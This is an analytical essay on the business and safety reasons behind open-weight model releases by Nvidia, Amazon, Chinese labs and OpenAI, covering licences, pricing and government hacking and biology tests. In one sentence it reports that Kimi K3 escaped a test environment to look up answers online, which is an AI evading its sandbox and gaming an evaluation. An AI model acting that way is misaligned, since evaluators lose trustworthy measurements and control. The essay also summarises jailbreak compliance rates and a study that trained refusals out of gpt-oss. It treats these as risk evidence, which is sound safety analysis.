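Amazon ran many of these tests itself and had a product to promote, but Ultra does just as badly on AutomationBench-AA, whose scores come from an independent leaderboard. A free model can limit what its rivals charge only if it is good enough, and Ultra is far from good enough on long programming jobs, which use a great deal of computing.

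Nemotron does better as a starting point for specialists. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026), the biotechnology company Lila Sciences trained Nemotron 3.5 Super VL further to design recipes for quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals. The resulting model was 61% accurate, which beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and it cost much less to run. Here Nvidia creates demand by helping a customer build something new, and the effect on the price of general-purpose models hardly matters.

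### Helping the competitors of its own customers

Nvidia's largest customers are cloud companies, and several of them sell closed models or host them for others. Helping thousands of smaller companies build their own models could annoy these customers. Lambert thinks Nvidia helps them anyway because it wants a market in which many companies run AI and buy chips, rather than one with a few giant buyers. Giant buyers can bargain for lower prices, and the biggest can afford to design their own chips, as Amazon and Google have done, which a hospital group that fine-tunes Nemotron will never do.

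The risk of retaliation is small for now, since the big customers can't yet replace all of Nvidia's chips with their own. Nvidia evidently doesn't mind supporting open-weight models publicly, since it helped lead an industry call for them in July (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*).

The strategy only works if other developers of open models can cover their costs, which Lambert doubts. Competitive models keep getting more expensive, and a developer that gives its weights away has no obvious income to match what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from selling access. Some developers are trying licences that give them a share of the revenue when another company hosts their model or builds a product on it. In the meantime, Lambert expects the open ecosystem to depend increasingly on Nvidia's money, and thinks Nvidia has a few years to show that the spending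 brings in profits. He thinks open models will most likely become cheap tools for specialised work, such as repetitive office tasks on private data, while closed models will still be used for the most valuable work.

That prediction is consistent with both the low scores of Nemotron 3 Ultra and the success at Lila Sciences. Nvidia would also do well if it came true, because specialised models run on chips too. Lambert favours fully open models, which makes his pessimism about their finances more convincing.

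In his view, Nvidia and Meta both make a complement cheap, but Meta does it to hurt OpenAI and Anthropic by giving away a strong model, while Nvidia wants other companies to learn to build their own models. Meta's approach requires a model close to the best, whereas Nvidia's requires good data, good code and patience, which may be why Nvidia publishes so much more than Meta does.

Nvidia says that members of its Nemotron Coalition, a group of outside partners, contributed data and expertise to Nemotron 4, so free help is probably another motive for releasing open models. This fits with its aim of selling chips, because better free models help to sell them.

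### Amazon's Ergo

In 2025 Matt Garman, the head of AWS, told analysts that he wouldn't give away a model that had cost billions to build. On 1 December 2026, the company released the weights of Ergo at AWS's annual conference. Ergo was then the strongest American open-weight model, although it trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro on most tests and the best closed models by a wider margin. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that Ergo scored 38 on an independent index and Kimi scored 47.

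Amazon designed Ergo for programming and for long office tasks that it carries out by itself. Peter DeSantis, who runs the company's work on AI models and chips, said at the conference that customers wanted the control that comes with having the weights. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that most of the good open models came from China and that customers worried about supply, security and new regulations. In July Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, had spoken of customers in health care and government who want to know what data went into a model (Fortune, 2026). Ergo does little for those customers, because its licence forbids using the model to reconstruct its training data.

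Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, gives the commercial reason that Garman left out: unlike a company that only makes models, Amazon can give one away and still earn money by running it. AWS charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo. Amazon develops its models and chips together, so AWS can be an especially good place to run the models.

Ergo produces over 400 tokens a second on Amazon's Trainium3 chip. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that a version called Ergo Turbo reaches 2,200 on a new system that pairs Trainium3 with a second chip. Only AWS offers Turbo. DeSantis promised to adapt other companies' models to the new system, which suggests that Amazon cares more about selling the chips' speed than about which model people choose.

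Customers can run Ergo outside AWS with standard software, but Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubts about how easy that would be at first. KIberblick found instructions for running it on Nvidia hardware. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight of its B200s. Few customers own such machines, so Amazon loses fewer sales by giving away the weights than one might expect, and some of the sales it does lose go to Nvidia.

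### A licence aimed at other hosts

The licence shows that Amazon expects to profit from hosting. Anyone may use Ergo commercially, modify it and sell the result, so even a software company with billions in revenue can use it inside its own product for free. But a company that offers Ergo to others as a hosted service needs a separate contract if its revenue exceeds $20 million in twelve months. According to KIberblick, this includes all revenue of the company and its affiliates, whatever they sell. The limit therefore covers almost any serious rival to Amazon's hosting service, while Meta's old limit of 700 million monthly users affected only a handful of very large companies.

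KIberblick found no rule in the licence about training other models on Ergo's output. Companies that make most of their money from selling models often forbid such training. Amazon loses little if somebody uses Ergo to build a better model, particularly if they then run it on AWS.

The two licences differ as the complement explanation predicts, because the companies are at different points in the supply chain. Nvidia sells to hosts, and its licence lets any of them offer its model. Amazon is itself a host, and its licence bars competitors from offering its model unless they make a deal. An assessment of danger would not produce this difference, since an attacker can download either model.

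### Ergo and Anthropic

Amazon also benefits when closed models succeed. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, it sells access to Claude through AWS, and it rents a great deal of computing to Anthropic. Ergo competes with Claude for programming work. Ergo scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE (74.2 to 71.3) but far lower on Amazon's private tasks (65.4 to 85.3).

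If an AWS customer switches from Claude to Ergo, Amazon still sells the computing but loses income from a more expensive model and hurts Anthropic, which it partly owns. Amazon gains a sale and loses nothing if Ergo attracts a customer who would have run Kimi on another cloud. DeSantis aimed his pitch at customers like this, who are already moving to open models. Ergo also gives Amazon a fallback if Anthropic raises its prices or moves its computing elsewhere. Fried reports that Amazon will keep selling Anthropic's models and release more of its own.

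### Could a test have stopped either release?

Nvidia and Amazon both have safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The paper lists both companies among those with rules on accountability and on updating the policy. It lists Amazon, but not Nvidia, among the nine that specify how often they will evaluate their models. Without such a rule, Nvidia has more freedom to decide when to test its models.

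The hacking risk from Nemotron 3 Ultra was probably easy to judge, because much better programming models were already public and an attacker would have had little reason to choose it. Its release therefore doesn't show whether Nvidia would hold back a riskier model that could help it sell chips. Nvidia's biology models need a separate assessment, because a specialised model can be dangerous even if it is bad at programming. Nemotron 4 also needs its own assessment, because Nvidia has added cybersecurity companies to the coalition that supplies its data and expertise, and knowledge that helps a model find flaws for defenders can also help attackers.

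Publishing the training data lets outsiders check whether Nvidia removed dangerous material, which they cannot do for Muse Spark Open. It also lets anyone with enough computing power put the material back and follow the same recipe. In December Nvidia announced Model Risk Bench, a framework that helps companies assess the models they use. It may well protect those companies, but a bank that checks whether its own assistant is reliable does not find out what other people will do with the weights.

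Amazon's rules are more definite. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets "Critical Capability Thresholds", and *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier* lists the three areas they cover: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and automated AI research that could lead to either. The framework bars Amazon from deploying a model that exceeds a threshold unless adequate safeguards are in place. Amazon's researchers applied these rules to Nova Premier, a closed model, and concluded that it was safe to release.

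That result does not apply to Ergo, because Amazon controls Nova Premier's safeguards but not Ergo's. Ergo's licence forbids removing the safeguards, yet KIberblick reported the day after the release that altered versions without them were already circulating on Hugging Face. Amazon therefore has to judge Ergo as if it had no safeguards. A model that exceeds a threshold should stay closed.

However, the thresholds for weapons and hacking count only the help a model gives beyond research and tools that are already public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was public and about as good as Ergo at programming. In Amazon's own comparison, Kimi scored higher on three of the four public programming tests and lower on the three private ones. To exceed the hacking threshold, Ergo would have had to be dangerous in some way that Kimi was not. Under Amazon's wording, a dangerous result could in principle have stopped Ergo's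 release, but such a result becomes less likely every time a competitor releases a better model. Meta's April framework avoids this moving baseline for hacking.

### What a seller of computing loses when models do harm

Criminals who run open models also pay for computing. An attack may even raise sales twice, first when the attacker runs the model and again if the victims run more AI to defend themselves. Commercial pressure to be careful therefore has to come from a source other than computing sales.

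A profit-seeking host will readily agree to police its own service but will resist withholding a model's weights. If criminals account for 1% of its income from a model, it loses that 1% by banning them, but by withholding the weights it loses every customer who insisted on having them. Amazon can police its hosting service, although its promise not to store customers' data there makes misuse harder to investigate. Ergo's size helps a little, because most attackers would have to rent machines to run it. Nvidia sells chips and seldom knows what anyone does with them, and a compressed copy of Bolt can run on a home computer.

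Liability gives both companies a modest reason for restraint. Amazon's licence bans attacks on other people's systems and, as KIberblick reads it, makes customers bear the risk alone if they use Ergo for certain high-risk purposes. The victim of an attack never agreed to that licence, so she could still sue. But she would have to show that the release caused her loss, which is difficult if the attacker could have used Kimi instead. Strong public alternatives therefore reduce a developer's legal risk as well as the marginal risk of its release.

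Reputation probably matters more to Amazon than to Nvidia, because cloud customers trust Amazon with their data. Amazon also publicly called for rigorous testing and safeguards in September 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026), so a serious attack using Ergo would be embarrassing. Few people would blame Nvidia for such an attack because it made the chips.

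Governments have the most influence, because they have to deal with the damage when somebody attacks a hospital or a power grid. They are also large customers. Argonne, a US national laboratory, and public research centres in Germany and Japan are building on Nemotron, and the US government decides which chips Nvidia may export. A government could make its purchases conditional on tests before a release. So far, the US government's interest in American alternatives to Chinese models has given both companies a reason to release more.

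## Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot: open models from China

Amazon aimed Ergo partly at customers who were uneasy about depending on Chinese models. Three of the companies that make those models have very different businesses. Like Amazon, Alibaba runs both an online retail business and a cloud service, the largest in China. DeepSeek started in 2023 with money from a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and sells little besides access to its models. Moonshot AI, a start-up also founded in 2023, depends on its Kimi models. If companies release weights mainly to sell a complement, Alibaba should be the most open of the three, and the other two should have much less reason to release theirs.

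### What each company has released

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their best models, while Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but has offered some of its strongest only through its own cloud.

| Company | Main open-weight models | Kept closed | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (April 2025), Qwen3.5 (February 2026) | Qwen3-Max (September 2025) | Mostly Apache 2.0 |
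| DeepSeek | R1 (January 2025), V4 Pro (April 2026), V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | No main language model | MIT |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (July 2025), K3 (July 2026), K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | The first Kimi | MIT with one added condition for K2, its own licence for K3 |

Moonshot sells access to a new model for a short while before anyone else can host it. It launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, and its weights followed in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

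When DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, it said it would stop running V4 Pro for paying customers on 14 September and send their requests to the newer model. People who had downloaded V4 Pro could keep using it.

### Alibaba and its cloud

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that he wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Google gave away Android's code but kept its app store closed. According to the technology blog Interconnected, Alibaba has similarly experimented with offering its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud, which brings in revenue and gets customers used to the platform.

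As with Meta, it makes commercial sense to sell the best model and give away weaker ones. Jamison and Yu's estimates are also consistent with this, since only Qwen showed a clear short-run return from openness.

The complement explanation works better inside China than outside it. Alibaba's cloud has few customers in the United States, and an American company that downloads Qwen usually runs it on its own machines or pays an American host, so Alibaba earns nothing directly. Alibaba may hope that some of these users will later rent a bigger model from it, or it may simply want the reputation. The Chinese trade article *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？* (李, 2026) gives demand for cloud services as Alibaba's motive but includes no figures.

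Alibaba can also profit from models it did not make. It invested about $800 million in Moonshot in the financial year that ended in March 2024, much as Amazon invested in Anthropic. Moonshot's Kimi competes with Alibaba's Qwen, but it still needs computing power, which Alibaba sells.

### DeepSeek's permissive licence

DeepSeek releases its models under the MIT licence, which software developers have used for decades. Anyone can use, change and sell them if they keep the copyright notice. The licence has no revenue threshold, so even the largest cloud companies can host DeepSeek's models without paying it.

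DeepSeek does sell its own hosting, very cheaply. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, gives off-peak prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, with a large discount for text stored from an earlier request. The programming job used as an example for Meta, which reads a million tokens and writes 200,000, costs $0.27 at these prices with no stored text. The same job cost $2.44 on V4 Pro in the spring. The new model is cheap to run because it uses only 8 billion of its 552 billion weights for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

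Hosting could therefore be DeepSeek's complement if the company ran its own models more cheaply than anyone else could. But it publishes the design along with the weights, so competitors can achieve the same savings. A business that depended on hosting income would probably protect it better, as Amazon did with Ergo.

Liang Wenfeng, who founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, gave other reasons in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He called open release more of a cultural act than a commercial one, and said it earned a company respect and helped it attract talented people. He also thought that keeping a model closed would hold off competitors only for a while. The licence fits this account, because a company that wants recognition and recruits benefits from every copy on somebody else's servers, whether or not the host pays. DeepSeek has also spent years releasing the product it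 sells, as one would expect from a company that believes in openness and has a backer who can afford it.

Catching up is still a possible motive for DeepSeek's open releases. CAISI (2026) estimated in the spring that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, so nobody has seen whether the company would keep releasing weights if it had a clear lead.

Open weights also help all three companies abroad, where many customers don't want to send their data to China. These customers can download a model and run it on servers outside China instead. CAISI, for example, tested V4 Pro on Nvidia chips in the cloud without needing DeepSeek's servers. This explains why a Chinese company would release weights even when an American company with the same business would not.

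### Moonshot wants the hosts to pay

Moonshot began with a closed model, the first Kimi. It attracted so little interest that the company decided to open its successors, according to Interconnected. This is unusually direct evidence that a company opened its models to get noticed. The strategy took time to work. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, according to CAISI.

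By March 2026, Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts, had passed $100 million, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Some businesses offered to commit tens of millions of dollars in exchange for priority. In July, demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscriptions, according to Shen's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026).

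Moonshot changed its licence with the same model. The K2 licence had added only one condition to the MIT text, that very successful products must display the name "Kimi K2". Willison (2026) notes that the K3 licence no longer calls itself a modified MIT licence. It keeps the naming rule and adds a revenue threshold for hosts:

| User | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (MIT) | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Company using the model internally | Free | Free |
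| Company that builds it into a product | Free | Free, but must display the name if the product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Host with revenue of up to $20 million in 12 months | Free | Free |
| Host with more revenue than that | Free | Must first make a separate agreement with Moonshot |

The threshold counts all the revenue of a host and its affiliates. Interconnected calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Under Moonshot AI's published terms, a company above the threshold that runs a hosting business needs an agreement before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose, not just hosting, except for internal use and use through Moonshot or its certified partners. For example, a large cloud company would need an agreement to put its own copy of K3 into a shopping assistant.

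Amazon later chose the same $20 million limit for Ergo, but it has plenty of machines and wants to keep rival hosts away from its model. Moonshot has too few machines, and it wants rivals to host its model and pay for it. It has sought revenue-sharing deals with American cloud companies and has reportedly signed some with smaller platforms, according to Outlook Business. Few customers can run K3 themselves, because its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes.

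An invented example shows what the clause is worth. Suppose customers want 100 units of Kimi a month at a price of 10 each, and Moonshot has enough machines to supply only 20. Under an MIT licence, Moonshot takes in 200 and other hosts keep the remaining 800. If the hosts must instead give Moonshot a fifth of their revenue, Moonshot takes in 360 without adding any machines.

DeepSeek could also use income like this, but it has chosen not to ask for it. The simplest explanation is that Moonshot needs income from its current models to fund the next ones, while DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it. A commentary summarised by Caixin Global argues that Chinese AI start-ups face investors impatient for profits, and that open release subsidises their competitors. It predicts that more companies will have to pay for the start-ups' models. It also suggests charging foreign cloud companies and exempting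 Chinese ones, a distinction the K3 licence does not make.

The licence explains how Moonshot earns money despite releasing the weights, but not why it releases them. Anthropic also shares revenue with cloud companies, yet it doesn't release Claude's weights. Moonshot must therefore expect some other benefit from releasing its own, and the failure of its closed model suggests that the benefit is publicity and the trust of foreign users. The complement strategy explains little here, since the model is the product Moonshot sells.

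Customers who use Kimi through a hosting company may get fewer rights than those who download it. The K3 licence does not forbid distillation, but Databricks, an American company that hosts Kimi models, calls them "proprietary" in its terms and bars customers from using the models' output to build competing models.

The new licence also brings a political risk. A host can download a model under the MIT licence without dealing with its developer. But as Interconnected points out, a contract between a host and Moonshot is a transaction that the US government could block if it decided to restrict Chinese models.

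### What the Chinese government encourages

China's cabinet, the State Council, called for more open-source AI in its August 2025 opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, a plan to spread AI through the economy. The council supported open-source communities, called for projects with international influence, and encouraged universities to give students credit for open-source contributions. The opinions contain no instruction for any company to release a particular model.

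Official support makes it easier for all three companies to publish weights, and they may expect subsidies or goodwill in return. But the same policy applies to each of them, so their businesses better explain why Alibaba has held back some of its best models, and why Moonshot charges large hosts and DeepSeek does not.

The government may soon give companies a more concrete reason to prefer open release. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) describe an October proposal from the commerce ministry that would require companies to get approval before sharing frontier models and some other technologies abroad. Open-source technologies would get that approval automatically. If the ministry adopts this and counts open-weight models as open source, a Chinese company could publish its weights worldwide more easily than license them privately to one foreign partner. They mention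 that the ministry may mainly want to stop Western companies from buying Chinese start-ups. Even so, the proposal would let the government tighten the rules for open models later.

### Fewer chips for Moonshot

The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally rent such chips in other countries. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reports that Moonshot was seeking access to Nvidia chips through European cloud companies. Moonshot also had a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

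A US rule that took effect on 19 November closed most of this gap. Advanced chips now need an export licence if they are in a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot dropped the Indonesian deal the same week the US announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

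Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is consistent with its recent pace, since K2, K2.5 and K3 came out roughly six months apart. But this is the worst case. The US government could grant some licences, and Moonshot could use Chinese chips or spend more of its computing on improving existing models, as it did when it turned K3 into K3.1 Pro.

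The rule is likely to reduce the number of models Moonshot releases, but not how open they are. It covers computing that Chinese companies use, so an American host can presumably still run Kimi for its own customers. In the example above, suppose Moonshot loses half its machines and can serve only 10 units. Its own sales fall from 200 to 100, while its income from other hosts rises from 160 to 180, so it depends more on letting others run its models.

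Slower releases would give defenders more time to prepare for each new model, but would not help with K3 and K3.1 Pro, which are already public.

### What government tests found

CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, tested K3 while Moonshot was still the only host. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

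K3 was well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open model at hacking in June. On the simulated company network that AISI had used before, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The testers also tried K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Chrome. It never gained full control of the target, while the best models did in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

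K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary attacker would get less help from those models than the testers did, but would get everything K3 can do. The practical difference between K3 and the closed models is therefore smaller than the difference between 17 steps and 28.5.

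For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular tested a copy of the model that it ran itself, as an attacker could. K3 did well on short technical tasks and was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

These results are evidence that K3 added some marginal risk, because it was better at hacking than the open models CAISI had tested before. Moonshot released the weights on schedule, four days after the assessment came out.

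CAISI's 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost. The model solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI had tested safeguards in a September 2025 evaluation. When the testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Refusals matter mainly on DeepSeek's own servers, where the company could enforce them.

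CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and has a political interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones. The British co-authors make the K3 assessment more credible, and some of the tests are public, so others can repeat them.

### Content rules and severe misuse

CAISI also measures censorship, which is separate from dangerous capabilities, since a model that avoids criticising the Chinese government can still help somebody break into a hospital's network. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was about as heavily censored in Chinese as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

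Chinese law makes this combination more likely. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures require output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid, among other things, content that incites people to overthrow the state.

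Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, a company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. Most of these risks concern politics, discrimination, business practices and personal rights. Under the standard's introduction, companies should also watch for malware and for chemical and biological weapons, but the standard sets no limit on how much a model may help with them.

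These rules apply to services, not to posting weights on an American website. Chinese companies usually offer the same models in their apps at home, so most of their open models probably go through the process anyway. Passing shows that a model met China's content rules, but it is poor evidence about what a foreign attacker could do with the weights after retraining.

In October the government proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It is unclear how these limits would work alongside automatic approval for open-source technology, since a general-purpose model can both generate malware and find software flaws.

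### What the companies publish

METR compared twelve safety frameworks, none of them from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. The companies do publish some safety work. DeepSeek added safety tests to the R1 paper it published in *Nature* in 2025, and these mostly measured how readily the model produces harmful text. Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard, a set of models that screen prompts and answers for unsafe content. Neither tests whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm.

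A company that publishes no such test may still have run one. Chinese companies have to assess their services for the authorities, and the results usually stay private. But outsiders cannot check private tests or tell from them whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

Moonshot has gone further than the other two in one respect. When it introduced K3.1 Pro, it said that it had removed material related to hacking from the training data and exercises, and that it did not want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also published results from its own test of exploiting real software flaws, which Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, compares:

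| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They left K3.1 Pro slightly worse at this test than DeepSeek's open model, which it would otherwise have beaten, so on these figures its release gave attackers little that they could not already download. The risk assessment changed the product, and a purely commercial developer would have had no obvious reason to train the weaker version.

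Moonshot sacrificed little, however. By its account, K3.1 Pro kept its general programming ability and came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a programming test. Despite the cuts, the model was also far better at hacking than K3, which suggests that much of hacking skill comes with programming skill. Moonshot also had political reasons to be careful. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and K3 attracted more attention in August when it escaped from a test environment to look up the answers online. The Chinese export proposal came only a week before the announcement, probably too late to have caused the cuts.

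Moonshot's rule is also weaker than it sounds. If the "absolute frontier" includes closed models, a developer that trails them can release almost anything. If it means the best open model, the limit keeps rising, as Amazon's does. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that another Chinese developer, Z.ai, delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. A delay gives defenders time, but attackers still get the full model once the weights are released.

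The cuts also may not last long. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training their models from scratch, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3. The new filtering therefore could not undo whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Someone with enough computing power might recover most of the missing 9.5 points by training the released model on hacking exercises. Moonshot could try this itself and publish the score.

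## OpenAI's gpt-oss: an open model from a seller of closed ones

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. A free model competes with what OpenAI sells, because the company earns most of its money from ChatGPT subscriptions and from developers who pay to use its models. A company that sells chips, cloud computing or advertising gives up few sales when it releases a model.

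The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights and runs on a single data-centre chip. The smaller one has 21 billion and can run on a good laptop. Both have the Apache 2.0 licence, so a cloud company of any size can host them without paying OpenAI. Meta later chose the same licence for Muse Glimmer.

### What OpenAI stood to gain

A company following a complement strategy should keep control of something people need when they use the free model. OpenAI has no obvious product of this kind for gpt-oss. Azure, AWS and several other services offered the model from the first day, but OpenAI did not offer it through its own paid API. OpenAI also receives no data from customers who run the model on their own machines, unless they choose to share it. Hosting income and usage data therefore explain very little about why OpenAI released the model.

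OpenAI wrote in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that open models "complement our hosted models". In the economic sense, they are complements only if the free model leads customers to buy more of the paid ones. For example, a bank might process confidential records with gpt-oss on its own machines and pay for a stronger model to write its software. OpenAI made gpt-oss compatible with the interface developers use for its paid models, so switching between the two takes few changes. But customers can switch in either direction, and finding out which is more common would require OpenAI's sales records.

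Customer demand is a simpler explanation. Willison (2025) quotes Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, as saying in April that start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. OpenAI's early partners included the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake. OpenAI lost few sales by serving customers who could not have used a closed model for the same work. It could have charged them for a licence, as software companies often do, but free models from DeepSeek and Alibaba probably made that unattractive.

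The timing suggests that OpenAI was also responding to DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025, two months before OpenAI announced its plan. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that year that the company could be "on the wrong side of history" about open source. Tessl thought OpenAI wanted to win back researchers and developers. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* also described the release as a response to Chinese competition.

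OpenAI also made a political argument, writing that American open models help to expand "democratic AI rails", which would appeal more to a government than to a programmer. Altman said he wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible" (Fortune (2025)). That aim would also have justified releasing OpenAI's best model, so it doesn't explain why the company chose a weaker one.

A possible complement appeared a year later. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* uses gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate a chip that OpenAI designed for running models. An open model is convenient for this because other chip makers can run it too. But the 2025 release can be explained without a chip strategy, and complements like this are easy to find after the fact.

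### Limiting the lost sales

Suppose OpenAI has 100 customers who each pay $10 a month. Twenty have tasks simple enough for gpt-oss, and the other 80 need a better model. If no comparable free model exists, releasing gpt-oss costs OpenAI up to $200 a month in revenue. If DeepSeek has already released one, those 20 customers can leave anyway, so the release costs OpenAI very little.

OpenAI reported that gpt-oss nearly matched o4-mini, a model the company was then selling, on core reasoning tests. But gpt-oss was less reliable about facts. Without internet access, it gave wrong answers to 49% of a set of questions about people, compared with 36% for o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It handled only text, and OpenAI directed customers who wanted images or built-in tools to its paid models.

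OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days after releasing gpt-oss, so the free model competed mainly with products that OpenAI was about to replace. Meta later did something similar when it released Muse Spark 1.2 as an open model after it had something better to sell.

### Delay and data filtering

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely over safety concerns, according to heise online. OpenAI may also have wanted time to make its model more competitive, because Moonshot released Kimi K2 that month. But OpenAI published an unusually thorough set of tests, so the safety explanation is at least credible.

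OpenAI had already tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering harmful material, especially about biological weapons, out of its training data. It reused filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. It also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources.

Halving the biology data seems to have achieved little. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After similar further training, the two models did about equally well on biology tests. O'Brien and colleagues had much better results, but they tried to remove nearly all the relevant documents, and their models were far smaller. Wallace and colleagues note that their finding is partly reassuring, because an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on the missing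 biology text.

### The worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had expertise in AI and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods on the larger gpt-oss model.

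OpenAI's researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to web browsing, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. OpenAI did not release either version.

They compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed o3:

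| Test | Adapted gpt-oss compared with o3 | Adapted gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Biology: finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Biology: long answers about creating a threat | Worse | No measurable difference |
| Biology: finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
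| Biology: four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 |
| Hacking: professional-level puzzles | 3 points worse | Not compared |
| Hacking: attacks on simulated networks | Both failed without hints | Not compared |

Some biology results were less reassuring than the comparison with o3 suggests. The adapted model beat human experts on the long answers but was worse than good experts at finding errors in lab procedures. Lab work often fails for practical reasons, so this weakness would matter to a novice.

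Further training barely improved hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

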